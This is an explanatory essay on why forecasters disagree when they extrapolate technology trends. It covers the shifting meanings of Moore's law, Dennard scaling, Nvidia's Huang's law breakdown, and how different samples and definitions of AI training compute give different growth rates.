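# Disputes over extending technology trends: how rival extrapolations of compute and hardware differ, and how to compare them

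## What extending a trend involves, and where forecasters part

Trend extrapolation is a method of forecasting that fits a curve to past values of a quantity, such as the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, and reads future values off the same curve. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The method does not require a theory of why the quantity grows, which is useful when nobody has a good one. But without a theory, people who agree on every past value can still disagree about the next one.

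Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed how researchers have applied quantitative forecasting to technology, narrowing 5,498 articles to 25 relevant studies. They report that no forecasting method is generally accepted as better than the others, because the choice depends on the available data and experts, the field, and the needs of the forecast's users. For extrapolation in particular, success depends on picking a suitable curve, which is one of several choices forecasters have to make themselves.

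### Growth rates and the shapes of curves

The growth factor is the number that multiplies a quantity over one year, so at 5x a year, 10 units become 50. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Each determines the other. For a growth factor g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, so a quantity growing 2x a year doubles every 12 months, one growing 2.5x doubles every 9 months, and one growing 5x doubles roughly every 5 months.

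Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. It can be slow, although people often use the word for anything fast. Savings at 2% interest, for example, grow exponentially but take 35 years to double. An S-curve starts out much like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its most common version, the logistic curve, is defined by a starting level, an initial growth rate and a ceiling. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

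These shapes are hard to tell apart early on, as an invented example shows. Suppose a quantity starts at 10. In the exponential column, it doubles every year. In the S-curve column, it follows a logistic curve with nearly the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 1,000. In the superexponential column, the yearly growth factor starts at 1.9 and rises by 0.1 each year.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | Superexponential |
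|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 38 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 139 | 176 |
| 6 | 640 | 393 | 969 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 721 | 6,299 |

Up to year 3, the columns differ by at most about 7%, a gap that modest measurement error would hide. By year 8, the highest value is almost nine times the lowest.

On a plain scale, in a chart 10 centimetres tall with 2,560 at the top, the exponential column's value for year 3 sits 3 millimetres above the floor. Year 6 reaches a quarter of the height, and the last two years take up the rest. The values double every year throughout, but most people would see a take-off around year 6. If the chart stopped at year 4 and was rescaled to fit, the same take-off would seem to happen around year 2.

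On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. If the axis starts at 10, each doubling now takes up the same 1.25 centimetres, so the exponential becomes a straight line. The S-curve bends below that line and the superexponential bends above it, which makes a log chart useful for spotting a change in the growth rate. But it also makes large errors look small. On a log axis from 10 to 10,000, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2 misses by only a tenth of the chart's height.

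Small differences in growth rate compound. Suppose two forecasters agree on today's value, but one expects it to grow 5x a year and the other 2.5x. After one year their forecasts differ by a factor of 2. After three years the forecasts are 125 and about 16 times today's value, a factor of 8, and after five years the factor is 32. The disagreement seems smaller when measured in time, because the slower forecast reaches 125 times today's value only about two years and three months after the faster one.

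If two forecasters agree on the growth factor but one starts from a present level twice as high, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 2 however far ahead they look. For long-range forecasts, a disagreement about the growth rate therefore usually deserves more effort than one about the starting point.

### The steps at which forecasters part

An extrapolation takes six steps, and two people with the same data can part at any of them.

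1. State the quantity: one forecaster extends the computing power behind the single largest AI model of each year, the other extends that of a typical large model, and both call the result "AI compute".
2. Choose and check the data: one starts the series in 2010 and keeps every point, while the other starts in 2018 and throws out values that rest on an outsider's guess.
3. Choose and fit a curve: one draws an exponential through the points and the other an S-curve close to its plateau, as happened with the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, a dispute that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) recounts from the exponential side.
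4. Set an error range, the interval within which the outcome should fall with a stated probability: one counts only the scatter of past points around the curve, and the other adds the chance that the curve itself is wrong.
5. Test the method: one is satisfied when the curve lies close to the points behind it, while the other asks for a hindcast, a forecast from only the data available at some past date, checked against what followed.
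6. Examine causes and duration: one treats a long run of steady growth as a reason to expect more of it, and the other asks what paid for the growth and when the money will run out.

These differences can cancel out for a while. If one forecaster starts from a level of 2 and expects growth of 2.5x a year, and another starts from 1 and expects 5x, both predict 5 for next year. Their predictions for the following year are 12.5 and 25, and for the year after that about 31 and 125. Agreement on the next data point is therefore weak evidence that two people agree about the trend, and a debate that compares only headline numbers can miss the step on which they disagree.

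### Disputes of fact, of method and of wording

It also helps to know what kind of disagreement has arisen at a given step, because different kinds need different remedies. In a dispute of fact, the two sides disagree about something that a measurement or a document could settle, such as how many chips a company installed last year. In a dispute of method, they accept the same data and definitions but forecast different values because they use different rules to extend the data. More facts about the past may not help much to resolve a dispute of method, but testing both rules on past data might.

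In a dispute of wording, the sides use the same word for different things. The check is to ban the word and have each side say in full what it means. If the disagreement disappears, the sides were not disagreeing about a forecast. This check takes the least effort of the three, so it makes sense to run it first.

Real disputes tend to mix these kinds of disagreement. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) asked whether progress in information technology is exponential, as the popular picture of Moore's law suggests. They used long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information that other researchers had published in 2006. They tested six historical trends, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected the exponential hypothesis for all six at statistically significant levels.

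That result concerns method, since the data were already available. It is a problem for anyone who has extended a constant percentage rate over several decades, because such a forecast relies on progress in computing being exponential in the strict sense. It does not contradict someone who uses "exponential" only to mean that computers improve by large multiples.

### What happens when many analysts share one data set

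The best-known study of how far competent people's conclusions can differ when they have identical data comes from outside forecasting. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

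The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met in their careers, arranged as 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question had scored the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. Each team chose its own statistical approach and worked alone at first. The teams then commented on each other's plans without seeing each other's results, and could revise their analyses before submitting a final answer.

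The organisers expressed the answers as odds ratios. A value of 1 means no association, and a value of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players at the dark end of the scale than for those at the light end. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive association, and the other nine found no significant association.

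The full range makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. Twenty-six of the 29 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.48, and the highest has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Still, nearly a third of the teams found no significant association.

Silberzahn and colleagues checked several explanations for the spread and found little support for them. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data were not significantly related to their results. Results from the nine teams with the most statistical expertise varied about as much as those from the rest. Teams whose plans other analysts rated more highly had a median estimate of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for the others.

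The teams did make different choices, using 21 different combinations of control variables and models that ranged from simple linear regression to Bayesian methods. The leader of one team found that including a player's league and club might account for some of the non-significant results. The teams then argued over whether those variables belonged in the model at all, since the data recorded each player's club when the data were collected, not when the card was given.

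Some of the spread may have come from the ambiguity of "more likely". It can mean an overall difference in how often two groups receive red cards, which an analyst can report with hardly any controls. It can also mean a difference that remains when comparing players of similar position, build and so on, which requires several controls.

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) extends the comparison beyond a single question about football. At least five analysts reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, for a total of 504 reanalyses. The analyst reached the original conclusion in 74% of them. Only 34% of the effect sizes that the organisers could compare matched the original within a narrow tolerance, and 57% did so within a tolerance four times as wide. Neither self-rated expertise nor a larger sample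 brought visibly closer agreement. The reanalyses thus reproduced the direction of a result much more often than its size. This matters for extrapolation because differences in the estimated growth rate compound over time.

Neither project was about forecasts. The football question, whether skin tone influences referees, was causal, but the data could support only estimates of an association. Nobody will ever be able to check those estimates against the true odds ratio, whereas a forecast for 2030 can be checked in 2030. Trend data also leave less room for choice because there are few control variables to argue about, but more because the forecaster applies the curve outside the range of the data. Even so, the same mechanism seems to apply to forecasts. An analysis requires a series of defensible choices, competent people make them differently, and one published answer doesn't show how much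 the others would have varied.

Economics offers closer evidence on forecasts themselves. In *Why do forecasters disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) studied monthly predictions of US growth and inflation for the years 1991 to 2008 by a panel of private-sector forecasters, 26 on average. The panel predicted each year's figure repeatedly, from 24 months ahead down to one month. Forecasters disagreed more at long range, with an average dispersion of growth forecasts of 0.42 at 24 months and 0.07 at one month. If they had disagreed mainly because they held different information, the disagreement should have been greatest at short range, since this month's news reveals little about growth two years away. Patton and Timmermann therefore conclude that the forecasters differed in their prior beliefs or their models.

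The differences also lasted. At horizons of up to a year, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 63% chance of being in that third again the following year, compared with 33% if positions were random. At longer horizons, forecasters in each third stayed there the following year more than half the time.

The inference depends on growth and inflation tending to return to a long-run average, so that the effect of today's news fades. A technology trend has no such average, so different information about today's level can still separate forecasts for ten years ahead. But a difference in level separates them only by a constant factor. If the gap between two technology forecasts widens with time on a log scale, the forecasters disagree about the growth rate or the shape of the curve, and agreeing on today's value will not make their forecasts match.

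## Stating which quantity the trend describes

Two forecasters can compare growth rates only if they are extending the same quantity. People arguing about Moore's law often aren't, because the name has been used for the number of parts on a chip, the speed of a processor and the price of computing. These have grown at different rates and slowed at different times, so Moore's law can be dead by one measure and still hold by another.

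### What Moore counted

A trade magazine asked Gordon Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratory, to predict the chip industry's next ten years. His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), starts from a trade-off in manufacturing. Putting more components, such as transistors and resistors, on one chip makes each component cheaper by spreading the fixed costs over more of them. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and past some point the growing share of scrapped chips raises the cost per component again.

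Moore tracked the number of components per circuit at which the cost per component was lowest. He put this number at 50 in 1965, reported that it had roughly doubled every year, and extended the doubling for ten years to reach 65,000 in 1975.

Even this short article contains two quantities. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore began with cost curves and then switched to a series of actual chips, which he presented as minimum-cost chips. On the cost curves, the cheapest size grew from about 10 components in 1962 to 50 in 1965, or 1.7x a year. At that rate, it would reach about 11,000 components in 1975, a sixth of Moore's forecast.

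Two rough estimates three years apart are a poor basis for any forecast, so the 11,000 only illustrates how much can depend on a switch that most readers would miss. In a talk thirty years later, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) justified the switch by explaining that costs rose steeply beyond the minimum, so the most complex chip on sale could not be much more complex than the one with the lowest cost per component.

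By 1975 the component count had stayed close to the trend of yearly doubling, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its sources. Since 1959, chip area had increased about 20-fold and finer lines had increased component density about 32-fold, which together give a factor of 640. Yearly doubling implied a factor of about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", largely the removal of unused space between components.

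Moore thought clever design could contribute at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips had almost no unused space left. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His factors imply a slightly faster rate, since 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling every 21 months. In 1995, Moore found that this calculated rate fitted the following twenty years better than the two years he had announced. The slowdown also began immediately, because the memory chips he had expected to delay it never reached the market.

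The 1975 forecast was also about a different quantity. Tuomi notes that Moore was now following the most complex chips, whatever their cost per component. In a chart Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips fell below his line by a factor of 10 to 1,000, so a forecast for the most complex chip was little help in predicting the complexity of a typical one.

The unit was also uncertain. The last chip in the 1975 series stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components. According to Tuomi, he then calculated his factors as if it had 64,000. At one doubling per year, the lowest and highest of these counts are two years apart.

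### How the name spread to speed and price

Tuomi also traces what happened to the name afterwards.

| When | What "Moore's law" described | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Components per chip at the lowest cost per component | 1 year |
| 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years |
| 1980s | Transistors per chip | 18 months |
| Early 1990s | Power of a microprocessor | 18 months |
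| 1990s | Computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months |

Moore told Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* that he "never said 18 months". An archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, traces the figure to David House, an Intel executive who was predicting chip performance. Performance could double sooner than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. Over ten years, doubling every two years gives 32x growth, doubling every 18 months gives about 100x, and doubling every year gives about 1,000x, so pairing a quantity with the wrong doubling time soon produces a large error.

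Moore himself stopped trying to restrict what "Moore's law" meant, saying that by 1995 it covered almost anything about semiconductors that made a straight line on a log scale. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) insisted that the law "is really about economics". Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes it as an industry synonym for regular reductions in both size and cost. Tuomi goes furthest, arguing that the law has no end in sight because it was never valid, and that it became popular partly because people could choose the interpretation and the data that suited them.

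A transistor's size and cost can fall at different rates, though the two are easy to conflate while both are falling. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* (2015), the chip-manufacturing specialist Chris Mack reported that over the previous decade, the area of a transistor had shrunk about 25% a year, while the cost of making a square centimetre of finished silicon had risen about 10% a year. The number of transistors per square centimetre therefore grew 1.33x a year and doubled every 2.4 years, while the number per dollar grew only 1.21x a year and doubled every 3.6 years. If the cost of silicon had risen 33% a year, transistors would have stopped getting cheaper, even with density growing just as fast.

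### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about three decades, processors gained transistors and speed together, which is why one name could cover both. The link was a set of rules for shrinking a transistor that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out. Suppose engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions, and the voltage that drives it, to 0.7 of their former values. Four things follow:

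- The transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5), so twice as many fit on a chip.
- It switches about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switch takes about a third of the energy. The energy is proportional to the capacitance, which falls to 0.7, and to the square of the voltage, which falls to 0.5.
- The power it uses is the energy per switch times the number of switches per second, or about 0.34 × 1.4, which is half of what it was.

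If a chip fits twice as many transistors in the same area and each uses half the power, it gives off the same heat per square millimetre. Moore expected something like this in 1965, when he wrote that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have grown for so long if the power used by each transistor had not fallen, because chips would eventually have melted.

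The scheme depended on lowering the voltage, but a transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch cleanly between on and off, and that minimum doesn't shrink with the device. Mack writes that as transistors shrank below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s, electrons leaked through them even when they were switched off, and engineers had to stop making large cuts in voltage. According to Shape of Code, chip makers reached two limits, a supply of about one volt and leakage through the thin insulating layer inside the transistor.

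If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size reduces the energy per switch only by the same factor. If the transistor also runs 1.4 times as fast, it uses as much power as before, and with twice as many in the same area, the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even at an unchanged speed, the heat rises by about 40%. Chip makers gave up the extra speed, and the resulting stall was not in the industry's own forecasts.

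An article in the magazine Asterisk dates the halt in clock speeds to 2004, and Shape of Code dates it to 2007. Some of that gap may come from whether the trend describes the fastest chip on sale or a typical one.

Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used many of the extra transistors to put several processing cores on one chip. Additional cores speed up work that software can divide into parallel parts, such as graphics or training neural networks, but they do little for a program that must run its steps in order. Two users of the same chips could therefore disagree about whether computers were still getting faster, and both could have had measurements to support their view.

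### Dead or alive

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead while defending the prices of new graphics cards. He meant that chips no longer doubled their performance at a given cost every year and a half. A few days later Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, declared the law alive and well, but he was talking about how many transistors Intel expected to fit into one package by 2030. A package can hold several chips, so this was not quite the quantity Moore described either. Both men also had a commercial interest in their claims, since Huang's made high prices look unavoidable and Intel makes its money from advanced manufacturing.

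They disagreed about more than words. Intel's *Press Kit* defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". By that definition, Moore's law is alive only if the cost per transistor keeps falling by almost half every two years.

Sources disagree about whether the cost per transistor has been falling at all. Asterisk, using data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that it stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Mack thought the cost was still falling up to 2015 but suspected that it would soon stop. If Asterisk's figures are right, Intel's own definition supports Huang.

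Another debate about hardware limits, which began among AI forecasters in late 2021, was about density and energy. The forecaster who started it extrapolated the trend in transistor density, which had increased more than 30-million-fold in 50 years, doubling about every two years, despite many announcements that the growth was about to stop. The industry's roadmap projected that transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028, which left room for a roughly 20-fold increase in the density of GPUs, the graphics processing units on which most AI models run.

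One critic replied that density was no longer the constraint. GPUs already used about as much power as designers could supply and remove as heat, so extra transistors would have to sit idle unless each operation took less energy. The critic instead forecast operations per joule, giving a 65% chance of a tenfold gain by 2028 and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The first forecaster answered that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed, so a designer with more transistors can run each one more slowly and get more work from the same power, at least for a while.

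Four years later, the first forecaster reviewed the argument. The densest chips on sale were only about 35% denser than the leading chip in the original data, and one of the roadmap's 2028 targets had slipped to 2033. Most people wanted to use density to forecast performance, but AI chips had become much faster despite the disappointing growth in density, partly because designers had devoted more of each chip to the kind of arithmetic that neural networks need.

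The bet on energy was harder to grade because it was unclear from the original forecast which kind of operation would count. A rough estimate put the gain in operations per joule at 2.9x so far for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but AI chips had moved much of their work to numbers with fewer bits.

### Huang's law taken apart

Huang's law is the name for the rapid growth in the speed of Nvidia's GPUs on AI tasks. In 2023 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a breakdown of this growth. Over ten years, a single GPU had become about 1,000 times as fast at inference, which means running a trained model. That is a doubling every year, the rate in Moore's first forecast.

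| Source of the gain | Factor | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | Once or twice more |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | Hardly |
| Sparsity | 2 | Only if models tolerate more zeros |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | As long as transistors improve |

The four factors multiply to 1,000 (16 × 12.5 × 2 × 2.5). The largest, 16, comes from storing numbers with fewer bits. The circuitry that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so moving from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. By the same rule, moving to 4 bits offers at most another factor of 4. A number can't be shorter than one bit, and models usually lose accuracy well before that.

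The second factor comes from instructions that carry out a block of multiplications at once. Each instruction uses a fixed amount of extra energy, and once that is small compared with the energy used for the arithmetic, larger blocks save little more. Sparsity means skipping calculations in which one of the numbers is zero. The factor of 2 applies only to models whose developers have set half the values to zero in a pattern the chip can use. Manufacturing, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed 2.5x in ten years, or about 10% a year.

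Extrapolating the 1,000x gain assumes that all four factors will repeat. If the next decade instead brings another 4x from number formats, 2x from sparsity and 2.5x from manufacturing, the total gain will be 20x, or 1.35x a year. Moore did the same exercise in 1975, when he removed cleverness from the factors he multiplied and got a slower trend.

The counterargument is that Nvidia's engineers may find a new one-off gain when the old ones run out. A forecast made ten years earlier that extended only the gains from manufacturing would have been too low by a factor of 400.

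The thousandfold figure also applies to a particular kind of use. For a developer who needs 16-bit numbers and has no use for sparsity, the format factor falls from 16 to about 4 and the sparsity factor disappears, which leaves roughly 125x in ten years, or 1.6x a year. Neither ten-year figure accounts for the chip's cost or power draw.

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, who researches ways of running AI models with short number formats, argued that GPUs were no longer improving in any way that could continue. He said that their performance per dollar had peaked around 2018 and that what followed was a series of one-off features. Dan Fu, who works on making AI software run efficiently, replied that developers were getting far less out of their chips than the chips could deliver, and that the models available at the time had also been trained on an older generation of hardware. Dettmers was mainly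 discussing the chip, while Fu was discussing how much useful arithmetic developers can get from all available chips. That amount can keep growing for years after the chips themselves stop improving.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard the research organisation updated on 5 November 2026, gives some evidence against Dettmers on the narrower question of whether chips still improve. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. But performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. One such jump is compatible with Dettmers's view that the recent gains are one-offs, so the 49% figure doesn't show whether they will continue.

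### Five quantities called "compute"

People who follow AI use "compute" for at least five quantities, and Epoch AI has published a growth factor for each. In the table, the stock, sales and OpenAI rows give computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Period | Epoch AI's figure as of |
|---|---|---|---|
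| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x a year | Since 2020 | November 2026 |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | About 4x a year | 2023 to 2025 | May 2026 |
| World stock of AI chips | 3x | During 2025 | May 2026 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5x a year | Since 2024 | November 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x a year | Since 2023 | November 2026 |

Someone who says that "compute is growing 5x a year" and someone who says it is growing 2.5x may therefore both be quoting Epoch AI correctly.

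Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, and the factor of 5 describes only the five models with the most training compute. Estimates of this rate have changed since 2018 as researchers revised their data. Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, training for longer or buying better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, the annual growth factor for performance per dollar, gives 5.2. This is close to 5 partly by luck, because the figures cover different periods, but it shows that most of the growth in training compute has come from spending, which makes that growth a poor measure of how fast chips improve.

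The May figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which warns that its estimates for individual companies are more tentative than the organisation's usual data. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is growth of about 3x a year. Measured in H100 equivalents, the same data centres grew about 4x a year, from roughly 100,000 to 400,000 to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work per watt.

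The total also leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might raise the total by about 25%.

Sales per quarter are a flow, and all the chips in existence are a stock. The two can grow at different rates for a long time. Moore describes a period in the 1970s when the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled each year. For AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock had tripled over the year, about 13 million were new.

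Suppose yearly sales stay at 13 million chips and none are retired. The stock still grows 1.7x in 2026 and 1.4x in 2027. If sales instead grow 2.5x a year, the stock grows 2.7x in 2026, and its growth rate then approaches 2.5x a year. Growth in the stock is therefore weak evidence of whether sales have stalled. A slowdown in sales growth also affects the stock only gradually. Epoch AI has already measured such a slowdown, from roughly 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024.

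The total also depends on whether a forecaster counts chips sold or chips in operation. A three-month delay between sale and use reduces the 20 million to 16 million, and a six-month delay reduces it to 12 million. Even a short delay has a large effect during fast growth, because recent sales make up much of the total.

Epoch AI's own publications give two growth rates for performance per dollar. The May newsletter says that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while the November dashboard gives 49% a year since 2023. Over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to 3.7x and 49% to 7.3x. Anyone who uses the higher rate for a long forecast is assuming that the period since 2023, which included one large jump, was typical.

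Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026), a press release from a market research firm, caused some confusion by reporting that growth in the largest models had slowed sharply. Omdia was counting parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, rather than training compute. It found that parameter counts had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after increasing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. A reader of the headline could easily conclude that training compute had stopped growing.

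Training compute can grow faster than model size, because developers can train a model of the same size on more data or for longer. But this doesn't fully explain a gap between 5% annual growth in model size and 5x annual growth in training compute. Over five years, the model would become 1.3 times as large, while its training compute would become 3,125 times as large. For a simple model, training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times the amount of data, so the data would have to grow about 2,400-fold.

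GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of text), according to Asterisk. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives at least 700 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. The two series probably also cover different models. OpenAI didn't publish the size of GPT-4, for instance, so a series based on parameter counts has to rely on guesses or leave such models out. Some very large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their compute can't be worked out simply from their size.

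### A complete label

A forecaster can prevent most of these confusions by writing out a label for the trend before arguing about its slope. The label has four parts:

- Quantity: what exactly is growing, and whether it is a stock, a flow or a ratio such as performance per dollar.
- Unit: components or transistors, watts or operations per second, and for AI chips also the number format. Prices need a base year.
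- Population: the single best item, the top five, a typical one, everything one company uses, or the world total.
- Period: the first and last dates of the data, and the date of the estimate if the source revises its figures.

The claim "AI compute is tripling every year" omits which chips are counted, how their compute is measured, the period covered and the source. A complete version would be: "The total peak speed of all AI chips sold worldwide, in H100 equivalents, tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026." This version is clumsy, but a critic can tell what would count as evidence against it. It also shows that the trend covers only one year, which is very little to extend.

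Anyone who says "Moore's law is dead" also needs to state which quantity they mean. One speaker may mean that the clock speed of the fastest processors has barely risen since the mid-2000s, another that the cost per transistor on the newest manufacturing process has not fallen since 2011, and a third that the number of transistors in the largest chip package will stop doubling every two years before 2030. The right data could settle the first two claims today because they are about the past, but the third is a forecast.

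## Choosing the data points and checking how they were measured

After defining what a trend measures, a forecaster has to decide which data points to include and how far to trust each one. Training compute is a good example of the first decision, because analysts have repeatedly estimated its growth since 2018 using different samples. The best-documented example of the second is the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task an AI model can complete.

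### Four samples of training compute

The first widely quoted growth rate comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI compared this with two different definitions of Moore's law. It first used a doubling time of 18 months, which would have given 12x growth over the same period, and later changed this to two years, which would have given 7x.

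OpenAI included results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. That left about 15 systems. The series starts with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from late 2017. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold from the start of the series to the end.

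Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. The two methods give results within 10% of each other for AlexNet. Other points needed more guesswork. For example, Google's translation system had trained on much more data than the version with published details, so OpenAI scaled its estimate up by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, which it took as the range of plausible factors.

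OpenAI aimed to estimate compute within a factor of 2 to 3, and errors of that size hardly change the doubling time. Growth of 300,000x is about 18 doublings. Tripling the last data point would add 1.6 doublings over the same period, which would shorten the doubling time only from 3.4 months to 3.1.

Ending the series with AlphaGo Zero mattered more. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In a 2021 analysis, Alex Lyzhov put the actual increase at 1.5-fold.

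*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses a much larger sample of 123 "milestone" models going back to 1952. Each model had to learn from data, have reported experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through a paper with more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onwards, the team relied on its own judgement because the papers had had little time to collect citations.

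The team removed a few models with unusually low compute and divided the rest into three trends. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. From 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for most models. Training compute for a separate group of very large models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015, started far above that trend and doubled every 9.9 months.

Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked out the very large models by eye and then looked for a statistical threshold that would reproduce their choice. They also tried lower thresholds. Including 32 models instead of 20 lengthened the group's doubling time only from 10.3 months to 11.6, so the exact boundary makes little difference. It is harder to tell whether the group is a separate trend at all, and the team was not confident about this.

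The larger sample does not by itself explain the disagreement with OpenAI. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models, close to OpenAI's figure. For the years after 2017, they found 4.5 months. Yet a single trend line fitted to the whole period gives 5.7 months, longer than in either part.

This is possible because the two lines don't meet. The second starts at about a twentieth of the value where the first ends, probably in part because the AlphaGo programs pull up the end of the first. An analyst who fits the two periods separately and quotes only the slopes can report fast growth throughout while hiding the large drop between them.

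Two years later, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) used three times as many estimates. Instead of picking frontier models by eye, it counted any model that was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Training compute for these models grew by an average of 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, but growth slowed around 2018. After the slowdown, the rate was 4.2x a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3x with them.

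Over five years, growth of 4.2x a year compounds to about 1,300x and growth of 3.3x a year to about 390x, so including or excluding two data points changes the forecast by a factor of more than 3. AlphaGo Zero had also distorted OpenAI's series, but in the other direction. An unusually high point makes growth look faster if it comes at the end of a series and slower if it comes near the start. Epoch AI justified leaving the two programs out on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. That reason holds whichever way the exclusion moves the slope, as any reason for dropping a data point should.

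Epoch AI's present figure, the 5x a year since 2020 for the top five language models, excludes the AlphaGo programs by definition.

| Estimate | Models included | Fitted from | Outliers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012 | Kept | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone models | 2010 | Lowest removed, very large ones separate | 5.7 months |
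| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2018 | Two AlphaGo programs removed | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top 5 language models at release | 2020 | Excluded by definition | 5.2 months |

The last three rates are close, although the rules behind them differ a good deal. In a separate check, Epoch AI found similar slopes for the top 5, 10 or 15 models and for start years from 2017 to 2019. This agreement is better evidence for a rate of 4x to 5x than any single fit, but it is weaker than three independent confirmations because the samples overlap heavily.

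The choice of which models to include has sometimes made a large difference to the measured growth rate. In Epoch AI's data up to June 2020, compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models of all sizes and 6.9x a year for frontier models. For language models as a whole, compute grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started small and caught up with the largest systems of other kinds around 2020. Extending that rate would have meant mistaking this catching up for growth at the frontier.

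### Models with undisclosed compute

OpenAI's 2018 analysis included only models with enough published information to estimate their training compute. Leading developers have since become much more secretive, and by 2025 outsiders usually had to infer the training compute of the largest models from indirect evidence. Epoch AI warns that the available public information limits what its database can cover. As early as 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason for the slower growth in training compute they saw among very large models.

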